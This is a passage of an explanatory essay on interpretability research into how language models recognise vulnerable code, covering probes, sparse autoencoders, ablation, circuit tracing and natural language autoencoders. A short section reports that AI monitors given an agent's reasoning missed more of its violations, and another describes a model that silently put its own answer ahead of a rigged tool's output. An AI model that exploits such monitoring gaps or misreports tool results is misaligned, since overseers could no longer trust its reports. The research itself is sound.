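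### What has to pass through the text

There is a strong argument that the log of a long search still contains much of the real cause. Information moves up through the layers during a forward pass, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps of calculation the model can do before it outputs a token. Later passes can reuse activations from earlier ones, but each layer can use only those from lower layers, so the limit remains. To carry out a longer chain of steps, the model has to write an intermediate result into the text and read it back.

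Test results also reach the agent through the text, so it can't learn that its test crashed the kernel until the scaffold adds the output. The log records the sampled tokens too, so it contains the point where a successful run diverged from a failed one.

A reader may not recognise that point, though, and more text doesn't always help someone check the model's work. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors with access to written reasoning generally detect more misbehaviour than those given only actions, and that longer reasoning tends to reveal more. But in a simulated security test described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI did not explain the difference or publish the number of cases. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have made some violations look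 acceptable.

The log is least informative about how the suspicion first arises. Before then, it may contain nothing relevant except the source code. A few forward passes later, it contains a sentence about the missing check, though the agent hasn't commented on thousands of other lines. A reason the agent gives after stating its suspicion can't have caused that statement, and a reason it gives beforehand still leaves us to explain why the network produced that reason.

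Researchers can narrow down the possible explanations without looking inside the network by editing the code and counting how often the agent still raises the same suspicion. Unlike the log alone, this would show which parts of the code the model responds to. But the model could respond the same way whether it is making a general comparison of the two ends of a range or recognizing a resemblance to one particular old bug, and the agent might write the same sentence in both cases.

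## What do a model's internals show about how it recognises vulnerable code?

Several studies since 2025 have found that vulnerable code and its repaired version produce different activations in a language model. The signal is weak, and it is unclear how much of it comes from the flaws themselves rather than from things that often accompany them, such as longer code or a lack of checks. As in Fort's test, the researchers chose the code in advance, so the results are about how models recognise vulnerable code, not how they search for it.

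### Highlighting the suspicious code

Before using language models to find vulnerabilities, security researchers trained smaller neural networks to label pieces of code as vulnerable or safe. A label doesn't show a programmer where to look, so other researchers developed methods to highlight the code that led to it. *Interpreting Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detector Predictions Based on Heuristic Searching* (2021) describes a method for finding the few tokens that contribute most to a detector's label.

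Different explanation methods often highlighted different code. *Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from libxml2, a library that reads XML files. One of its functions counts the characters in a string. If the string is long enough, the counter overflows and becomes negative, the program reserves too little memory, and copying the text into that memory causes a crash. Three methods explained the same detector's verdict on this code. One highlighted code close to the crash, another the counting function, and the third both the line that stores the length and a line that the program never reaches when it crashes.

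Ganz and colleagues checked such explanations with directed fuzzing, which steers test inputs towards chosen lines. If the program crashes on or soon after a highlighted line, the explanation probably points to a real defect, but the crash doesn't show that the detector used that line. In the libxml2 example, the detector no longer classified the code as vulnerable when two lines of the counting function were missing, one of them irrelevant to the flaw. Its classification didn't change when a line close to the crash was missing. The highlighting that best described the flaw was therefore a poor indication of which lines the detector used.

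Some detectors had learned shortcuts. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined a dataset of 39,757 code snippets in which certain buffer sizes seemed to appear only in vulnerable code or only in safe code. VulDeePecker, an early neural detector, relied on these coincidences, and a simple linear classifier did better on the same data. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) found that leading detectors with up to 70% accuracy could not distinguish vulnerable functions from patched ones. Many newer studies therefore compare a function before and after its fix. The two versions have the same purpose and usually the same style, which removes many of the shortcuts.

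### A feature for unsafe code

Highlighting shows which parts of the input matter, but not what the network represents when it reads them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues looked for these representations in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). They trained sparse autoencoders, which are small separate networks that rewrite the model's activations as combinations of features. Each feature is a direction in the activations that stands for one recognisable concept. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

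To find a feature for security flaws, Templeton and colleagues checked which features best separated secure from vulnerable code in a small set of examples. One was active on both vulnerable code and images of people bypassing security measures, so it seems to represent something broader than a particular coding mistake.

The researchers then set the feature to five times its highest recorded value while the model wrote a short C program that copies the text "Hello, World!". Normally, the model reserved one byte more than the length of the text, because C marks the end of a string with a zero byte. With the feature turned up, it left out the extra byte, so the copy ran past the end of the reserved memory. It also failed to release the memory.

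This experiment shows that the feature can affect the code the model writes, but not that the model needs the feature to detect a flaw in someone else's code. To test that, researchers would have to turn the feature down and check whether the model still detects such flaws.

Templeton and colleagues did something similar with another feature, which responds to errors in code. It was active when the variable name "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not when the same misspelling appeared in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and to writing through a null pointer. When the researchers set the feature to a large negative value, the model predicted the output a faulty program would have produced without the error. A large positive value made the model invent an error message for a correct program.

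In this experiment, changing one feature changed whether the model responded to a bug. But the bug was a misspelled variable, which stops a program immediately, while the OpenBSD flaw went unnoticed for 27 years. The experiment also pushed the feature far outside its normal range. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such features, and say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether features faithfully capture the model's computations.

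An autoencoder may not learn a separate feature for a subtle flaw. *SAGE* (2026) argues that strong signals such as syntax often drown out the weaker ones associated with vulnerabilities. An autoencoder learns to reproduce the activations as a whole, so it can drop a faint, rare signal with little increase in error. *SAGE* therefore modifies the autoencoder to preserve weak signals. If an ordinary autoencoder finds no feature for a missing range check, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

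### What probes can read

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property off a model's activations. Researchers give the model labelled examples, record the activations and train the probe on them, leaving the model unchanged. A linear probe calculates

z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the code is vulnerable. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Its simplicity is useful here, because a complicated classifier might learn to detect vulnerabilities by itself, while a linear probe can only use information that the network has already put into an accessible form.

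In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) compared linear probes with the models' own answers. They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, on nine types of vulnerability. When they described a type and asked whether the code had it, the models were right 51%, 49% and 40% of the time, no better than guessing. Probes on the same models were right 69%, 79% and 82% of the time. However, each probe covered only one type of vulnerability, and its training and test examples came from the same dataset.

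Yu and colleagues also tested whether these differences in activations affect the code a model writes. In one version, they subtracted the average activations on vulnerable code from those on secure code, then added the result to the model's activations whenever a probe indicated a risk during writing. For the 7-billion-weight model, the share of programs in which an automated analyser found none of the main vulnerability types rose from 76.8% to 84.0%. The best of their four methods reached 85.7%.

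Pushing the other way should have made the code less secure, but the first method lowered the share only to 75.5%. A second method, based on the probe's weights, raised it to 80.4%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the vectors for different vulnerabilities may partly cancel when added. The first method also improved the model's score on an ordinary programming test from 79.9% to 81.4%. The vectors may therefore contain some information about general code quality, which would fit the researchers' remark that buggy code is more likely to be vulnerable.

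A harder test is whether a probe works on types of vulnerability that were not in its training data. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on Python functions with four types of vulnerability, including SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. Wiryadi then tested the probes on real vulnerabilities of other types, from other projects. For the 147 that programmers had fixed by changing a single function, Wiryadi scored the function before and after the fix and counted how often the flawed version scored higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

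| Model | Probe | Model's answer, no reasoning | Model's answer, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 49.0% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 33.6% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 56.2% |

The two right-hand columns use the probability that the model gave to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the function was vulnerable. The models' written answers were much less informative because they were the same for both versions of the function in 72% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A small difference in probability usually didn't change the written answer.

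The probe beat the model's own probability in all five cases, but its lead over models that had reasoned first was statistically significant in only one. The 61.2% for the smaller Qwen model has a 95% interval of about 53% to 69%. In preliminary runs, probes for types of vulnerability found mainly in C and C++ did no better than chance. Wiryadi doesn't know whether the language, the number of examples or the type of flaw was responsible. This result matters for the case discussed here because OpenBSD's kernel is written in C.

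### Good at pairs, poor at single functions

Another study did find a signal in C. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, examined eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion weights. Their main dataset contained 1,618 pairs of C code samples from before and after a fix. At each layer, they calculated the average activations for the vulnerable samples, v̄, and for the secure ones, s̄, and took the direction from one to the other:

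d = (v̄ − s̄) / ‖v̄ − s̄‖

The denominator gives d a length of one. Among pairs not used to calculate d, the vulnerable version lay further along d than the secure version in 87–88% of cases through most of the network, and in about 70% at the last layer examined.

However, when a probe scored samples individually, its best AUROC was only 0.648. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable sample scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

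Both results can be true, because the first comes from comparing two versions of the same code and the second from comparing unrelated code. Suppose three repaired functions score 10, 20 and 30, and their vulnerable versions score 12, 22 and 32. The vulnerable version scores higher in every pair. But if we compare each vulnerable function with all three repaired ones, the vulnerable one scores higher in only six of the nine comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. This happens because scores vary more between functions than between the two versions of each function.

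Melo and colleagues describe the information as relational, meaning that it is easier to read as "A is riskier than B" than as "A is vulnerable". The network processes the two versions separately, and the researchers compare them afterwards. The results fit a simpler description, in which a vulnerability shifts the activations slightly in a fairly consistent direction, while other differences between functions shift them much more.

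The same activations show the type of vulnerability more clearly. When Melo and colleagues trained probes to tell two types apart, the median AUROC was 0.877. But different types tend to occur in different kinds of code, such as database queries and memory handling, so a probe could succeed by recognising what the code is for. Consistent with this, the probes did much worse at telling apart types that all involve memory, where the AUROC was often between 0.58 and 0.72.

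A more flexible probe might do better on single functions. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained one that can weight some tokens more than others, and used it with three newer open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. The prompt contained the function and, where available, information about the surrounding software. On 435 pairs from PrimeVul, a dataset of real C and C++ vulnerabilities, the probe was 58.9% to 60.0% accurate. The models' direct yes-or-no answers were 7.4 to 8.7 percentage points less accurate.

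With GLM-5.3-Flash, the probe labelled both versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and reversed the labels in 2.3%. In the remaining three quarters, it gave both versions the same label. So when the probe gave the two versions different labels, it was usually right, which is similar to what Melo and colleagues found. Judging single functions was still difficult with the larger models.

When Lbath and Amini averaged the activations across all tokens, accuracy in a validation test fell by 4.2 points. They take this as a sign that the evidence lies in a few tokens. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, using a direction that represents code security. In one example, the tokens most strongly aligned with security were all in the safe function, while the insecure function had tokens pointing strongly the other way. Many flaws are this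 localised. For example, a program might call the C function gets, which doesn't limit how much it reads, when fgets would have been safe. The OpenBSD flaw is spread over several lines, and none of them looks as obviously wrong as a call to gets.

### Removing parts of the network

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Ablation tests this directly by switching off part of the network or replacing that part's activations with their average.

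In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) used ablation on Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers and eight attention heads per layer. They gave it 472 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable. They measured how sharply each head focused its attention on particular tokens, then compared the results for vulnerable and safe functions that the model had labelled correctly. The five heads with the largest differences all focused more sharply when the code was safe.

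Al Atiiq and colleagues call these heads "safety detectors". They think the heads respond to signs of careful programming, such as a check that an index is within bounds, and that the model labels code vulnerable when these signs are absent. The researchers also identified 20 neurons in layer 7 that were, on average, more active on vulnerable functions. They then removed parts of the network and repeated the classification.

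| Part removed | Vulnerable functions labelled correctly | Safe functions labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The first row is 100% only because Al Atiiq and colleagues tested just the functions that the intact model had labelled correctly. The percentages in the table and the paper's overall accuracies fit a test set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If these were all the correct answers, the intact model had recognised 83 of the 236 vulnerable functions, or 35%. The fall from 100% to 6% would then mean that the model stopped recognising 78 of those 83.

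Removing layer 11 also made the model much worse at judging safe code. Overall accuracy fell to 48.9%, whereas a model that called every function in this test set safe would have scored about 73%. An entire layer does many things, so removing it may have disrupted the model's general ability to read code or answer the question.

The result for the 20 neurons is more specific, because the model still labelled 94.1% of safe functions correctly. But Al Atiiq and colleagues don't report comparing them with 20 randomly chosen neurons. They also appear to have tested the neurons on some of the functions they used to select them, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

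The ablations don't fit the safety-detector account well. If the model calls code vulnerable when safety detectors are inactive, switching one off should make it call more code vulnerable. But removing the layer 0 head, the only one of the five in the table, made the model call more vulnerable functions safe and hardly changed its answers for safe functions.

The paper's description of the model's default answer has the same problem. Al Atiiq and colleagues write that the model defaults to "vulnerable" when it can't identify familiar safety patterns. To explain the ablations, they write that its default state is "neutral or safe". Both statements could be true, since the first is about an intact model and the second is about an ablated one. But someone would have to explain why removing a safety detector doesn't have the same effect as giving the model code without any signs of safety.

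### Length, checks and other explanations

Code length could account for some of these results. It is a particular concern for the safety detectors, because an attention head has to divide its attention among all the tokens it can see. In longer code, the attention tends to be more spread out, even if the head has nothing to do with security. Al Atiiq and colleagues calculate a head's score as

I = (m_V − m_S) + 0.5 × (H_S − H_V)

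where m is the average of the highest attention weight, H is the entropy, which measures how widely the attention is spread, and V and S stand for vulnerable and safe functions. If a head spreads its attention evenly, doubling the number of tokens increases the entropy by ln 2, or about 0.69. So if the vulnerable functions were twice as long as the safe ones, this alone could lower the score by about 0.35. The five safety detectors have scores between −0.41 and −0.49.

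This calculation doesn't prove that length is the cause, but the paper reports no control for it. Length may also affect the paper's counts of active units. Al Atiiq and colleagues counted about 25,000 to 220,000 active units per layer for vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. The model's internal list for a single token has only 2,304 numbers, so these counts probably add up many tokens and would be higher for longer functions.

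Melo and colleagues checked whether their probes were relying on sample length, because the vulnerable samples in their main dataset were 20% longer on average. They removed the part of the activations that length could predict and trained the probes again. The best AUROC for each model remained between 0.64 and 0.66. They conclude that length doesn't fully explain the direction either, but they give detailed figures only for the AUROC, not for the 87–88% of pairs.

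Wiryadi's study has no comparable control. For four of the five models, Wiryadi summarised each function by the highest value of each activation across all its tokens, and these maxima tend to be higher in longer functions. If fixes usually made functions longer, a probe could rank many pairs correctly by treating longer functions as safer.

Many fixes add a check, so a probe trained on code before and after fixes could learn to count checks, whether or not they prevent anything. It would probably get the OpenBSD pair right, because the patch added two conditions, but its score wouldn't show whether the model had detected the wraparound. Researchers could test this by adding a useless check to the vulnerable version. If that changed the score as much as the real fix did, the probe would be responding to the added check and not to the repair.

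Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest a similar test as a possible attack, but don't report trying it. Someone would add irrelevant checks to vulnerable code so that the model classifies it as safe. Their account also makes the OpenBSD flaw a difficult case, because the function checked only the end of the range. A head that responded to range checks in general could have made the code look safer than it was.

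The direction that Melo and colleagues found might represent editing in general. They acknowledge this and suggest comparing fixes with harmless changes, such as simplifying code without altering what it does. Suitable data in C are scarce, and a comparable C++ dataset they mention has only 16 examples. The direction transferred between types of vulnerability. For instance, one calculated from memory errors ranked about 84% of information leaks correctly. The models may have a general representation of insecurity, but old code and its replacement could also differ in ways common to all kinds of fixes.

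Some evidence suggests that the models' own answers depend on superficial properties of the code. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained a classifier only on code metrics, which are simple measures of properties such as size and complexity. The classifier did as well as the best language models they compared it with. When they changed a metric, the language models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount. More recent models may rely less on such properties, since Mythos Preview has found flaws that take long chains of reasoning to detect. But a signal in the activations of an older or smaller model could still reflect them.

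### From many functions to one discovery

Classifying single functions well would still be only part of searching a program for vulnerabilities. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Lbath and Amini's probe flagged about 60% of vulnerable functions and 40% of safe ones. In a program with 1,000 functions and one vulnerability, it would raise about 400 false alarms and have about a 40% chance of missing the vulnerability. An agent can also investigate suspicious code further, which none of these probes measure.

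Most of the studies also used models small by current standards, and the only commercial model whose features they examined dates from 2024. Melo and colleagues explicitly leave open whether much larger models organise this information in the same way. A stronger model might represent a missing check more clearly, or combine several facts about the code in a way these methods don't detect.

Even with the right model, an average over many functions is weak evidence about one discovery. Suppose a researcher applied a probe like Wiryadi's to the OpenBSD function and it scored the flawed version higher than the repaired one. A probe as good as those in Wiryadi's study would do this about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were random, so the result would hardly help to decide whether the network had recognised this flaw.

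The ablations have the same limitation. Without the 20 neurons in layer 7, Gemma still recognised about half of the vulnerable functions it had recognised before. The neurons seem to have been necessary for recognising only some of the functions, and the average doesn't show which ones. Explaining how a model recognised a particular flaw requires following its computation on that piece of code.

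## Can a single finding be traced through the network?

Circuit tracing follows a network's computation on one input and produces an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others and the output. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in March 2025 and used it to work out how a model completes short pieces of text. A vulnerability search can be thousands of times longer than those texts. Many flaws also consist of something missing, which the method handles badly.

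### From one input to a map

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a map of neurons would be hard to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore begins by training a substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like the sparse autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues used, it consists of features. But an autoencoder only rewrites the activations at one point in the network, while a transcoder predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so it can replace a step of the calculation. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

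Training rewards the transcoder for accurate predictions and penalises it for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The substitute is imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons with features in an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases, on a test limited to tokens that the original model predicted correctly but without much confidence. To match the original exactly on a particular input, the researchers add error terms for whatever the features missed. They also freeze the attention patterns, recording how much each attention head drew from each earlier token and treating those numbers as fixed.

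The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

effect of s on t = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of feature s on this input, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection from s to t, added up over all the direct routes between them. The sum of all the effects on t, including those from input tokens and error terms, is t's total input. If the total exceeds a threshold, t is active.

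Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that makes the model write "Austin". A feature for capital cities has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to the same "Austin" feature, and error terms add 0.8. The total input to the "Austin" feature is (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.4) + 0.8 = 4. Half of that input comes from the Texas feature, and a fifth comes from the error terms, which have no known meaning.

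Repeating this for every active feature can give millions of connections even for a short input, so the software prunes the graph. It converts each feature's inputs into shares and multiplies the shares along each path. If the Dallas feature supplies 60% of the input to the Texas feature, and the Texas feature supplies 50% of the input to "Austin", then the path from Dallas through Texas supplies 30% of the input to "Austin". A feature's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output, and the software removes the features with the least influence.

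The nodes in a graph are features, tokens and error terms. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of them, and the graph then accounts for about 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Heavier pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. A score of 1 would mean that none of the important input came from error terms or pruned nodes.

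Researchers then label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group features that play the same role. They do much of this by hand, and the labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could test features for addition on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The tests showed that a feature they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5" responded more specifically to adding a number that ends in 6 and one that ends in 9. Nobody can list every possible piece of code, so a label such as "unchecked value" would be much harder to verify.

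The last step is to test the graph on the real model, because the substitute could compute the same output in a different way. Researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of switching the first one off. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings. In a broader test, the substitute predicted the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later, but its errors grew with each further layer.

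### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital.

The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to strengthen the ones that make the model write "Austin". The other was a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

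Lindsey and colleagues then tested the longer route. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They also replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence and recorded which features represented California. When they replaced the Texas features with those California features as the model processed the original sentence, it answered "Sacramento".

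A similar experiment would give strong evidence about how the model found the OpenBSD flaw. Suppose a graph suggested that the model had combined "nothing checks the start of the range" with "byte numbers wrap around". If the graph were right and researchers suppressed the features for wraparound, the model should still mention the missing check but describe it as harmless.

The Dallas example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. With practice, a researcher could sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes. The overall picture usually became clear within one to two hours, and testing it could take longer. The best-known examples are short. The Dallas prompt has nine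 words, and another example is a two-line poem.

The tools have improved since then. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free software package that makes these graphs for popular open-weight models. Users can also set features to any value and see how the output changes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6, the model that reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in Vidoc's trial. They gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the question, and that when it wrote its answer, it attended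 more strongly to this early result than to the tool's output. An agent's run contains many steps in which the model weighs its own expectation against a test result, but those steps can involve hundreds of lines of kernel code rather than a simple sum.

### What the graph leaves out

Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so any path that leads back to one ends there. Even the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malware that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its origin. Transcoders tend to do worse on text unlike their training data, which could be a problem with unusual kernel code.

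The original graphs also show what information moved between tokens but not why an attention head attended to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on option B, but not to anything that identified 1945 as the correct year. Someone who used such a graph to study the OpenBSD flaw might see that the model had connected a comparison with a line further up the function, but not why it had picked out that line, even though picking it out could be most of the discovery.

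*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the results to the graph. This gives the explanation many more parts, because attention depends on pairs of features, one on the token that receives information and one on the token it comes from. With 235 active features on each token, there are up to about 55,000 such pairs for each attention head and pair of tokens.

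The most serious gap for this question is that a graph normally shows only active features, while a feature can also matter because it was suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when someone asks a question. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. To explain why the model answered, researchers therefore have to look for the features that were suppressed.

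A model could recognise a missing check in much the same way. Code that uses a number received over the network might raise suspicion by default, and features that represent a range check might suppress it. In the flawed OpenBSD function, nothing would suppress the suspicion about the start of the range. The graph would show the suspicion and perhaps the dangerous line, but not the missing check that made the code vulnerable. The inactive "safety detectors" that Al Atiiq and colleagues propose for Gemma would cause the same difficulty, if they are right. However, a model could also have a feature that is active when a value is unchecked, and this would appear in the graph.

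### What tracing a whole search would take

An attribution graph explains one predicted token, so a complete account of a run would need a graph for every token the model wrote. The estimate below assumes a run in which the model wrote 10,000 tokens and had an average of 25,000 tokens of code, test results and its own text in its context. For comparison, Heelan's shorter prompt alone contained 27,000 tokens. The estimate also assumes that figures measured on Claude 3.5 Haiku, mostly with short prompts, would hold for a much larger model and a much longer text.

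| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 10,000 | One for each token written (assumed length) |
| Active features per graph | 5.9 million | 25,000 tokens (assumed) × 235 features per token (Ameisen and colleagues) |
| Nodes per graph after pruning | About 590,000 | Assumes pruning removes nine-tenths, as it does on short prompts |
| Reading time per graph | 1 to 2 hours | Lindsey and colleagues, assumed to hold for longer prompts |
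| Total reading time | 10,000 to 20,000 hours | 10,000 graphs × 1 to 2 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need five to ten years to read the graphs, without testing any of them. It could take much longer, because nobody could read a graph with 590,000 nodes in two hours. It could also take less time, because most of the 25,000 tokens probably have little effect on any one prediction, so pruning might remove far more than nine-tenths of the nodes, and because many of the tokens would be uninteresting, such as the second half of a variable's name.

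Computing the graphs would also take a lot of computation. The software runs one backward pass through the model for each active feature to find what influenced it, so the work grows in proportion to their number. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues suggest starting from the output, following only the most influential features, and stopping after a set number. If the software stopped after 5,000 features per graph, which is another assumption, 10,000 graphs would take 50 million backward passes.

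Somebody would first have to train a transcoder for the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this would take about 210 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, for the version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. For the version with 9 billion, they estimate about 3,800 hours, which also assumes more features and more training text. That is a modest amount of computing for a large company, but both models are far smaller than the ones that find the hardest flaws.

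A finding that depends on more steps would also be harder to explain in full, because the graph for every step has to succeed. If there are three steps, and each graph independently has a one-in-four chance of giving a satisfying explanation, all three succeed only about 1.6% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, since a transcoder that represents kernel code well would help with all three steps.

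Even 10,000 good graphs would not automatically form one explanation. A graph can show that the word "unchecked" depended on a sentence the model had written earlier, but explaining that sentence requires other graphs. The program also chose tokens partly by chance. Some steps happen outside the network, such as when the scaffold adds test results to the text. The log records these steps exactly, so a full account would have to alternate between graphs and log entries.

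### Tracing only the part that matters

To explain how the model recognised the flaw, researchers could trace a few well-chosen tokens instead of the whole run. They could start with the token where the suspicion first appears in the text, after using resampling to check that the sentence containing it affected the outcome. Analysing ten such tokens would take 10 to 20 hours at the rate Lindsey and colleagues report.

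The model may have formed the suspicion before that token, though. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Replacing these features with one for "green" changed the last word of the second line only when done at the line break. The researchers found such plans in about half of the poems they examined. A model reading code could similarly form a suspicion at the end of a line or function and write it down much later, so the graph has to include the tokens of the code.

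Sparse features can help locate such points. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes monitoring samples of the model's training runs for features linked to concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. Anthropic flagged a run if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Researchers could similarly scan a vulnerability search for features linked to missing checks or memory errors, then make graphs only for the places where those features were unusually active. But the scan would miss a flaw that the features don't represent.

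Comparing the flawed code with its repaired version would help researchers identify relevant inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison. They used prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin, to find features that were active for one name and not the other. With the OpenBSD function, researchers would look for features that are active on the repaired version but inactive on the flawed one. One of them might represent a check on the start of the range. If activating that feature while the model reads the flawed code made the suspicion disappear, its inactivity probably helped cause the suspicion.

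The official patch adds two checks at once, so researchers would learn more from two versions that each add only one. A third version with a useless check would serve as a control, as it would for probes. Each version needs its own attribution graph, but that still means a few dozen graphs rather than 10,000.

This comparison could fail if the transcoder has split one idea into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A model may likewise have separate features for missing checks in network code, image files and login forms. Researchers would then have to group these features before they could say whether the OpenBSD finding relied on a general skill.

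### Turning activations into sentences

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, produces text that people can read without studying a graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a full account of it in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model. The verbalizer receives the activations from a single token at one layer and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recreate the original activations.

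Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activations, and 1 means it is perfect. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8.

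A description could score well without being true or even readable, and the two copies of the model could in principle develop a private code. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on descriptions by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing as it read each text. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. These changes lowered the reconstruction scores only slightly, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

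Researchers can also test the descriptions by intervening on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the poem about the carrot and obtained a description that mentioned a rabbit. They edited it to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. About half the time, the model then ended the next line in "mouse" or "house". In a vulnerability search, researchers could edit a description from "the start is unchecked" to "the start is checked" and see whether the model stopped treating the code as suspicious.

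But the descriptions often contain false details. One description for the poem quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions for neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to determine whether an individual claim was true.

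An explanation of a vulnerability finding depends on the details. If the descriptions at ten tokens in a row mention "missing validation", that is fairly good evidence that the model represents something of the sort. A description that mentions the unchecked start of a range and a comparison that overflows would be much more informative, but such specific claims are more often false. Researchers can check a claim about the prompt by reading the prompt, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model has concluded.

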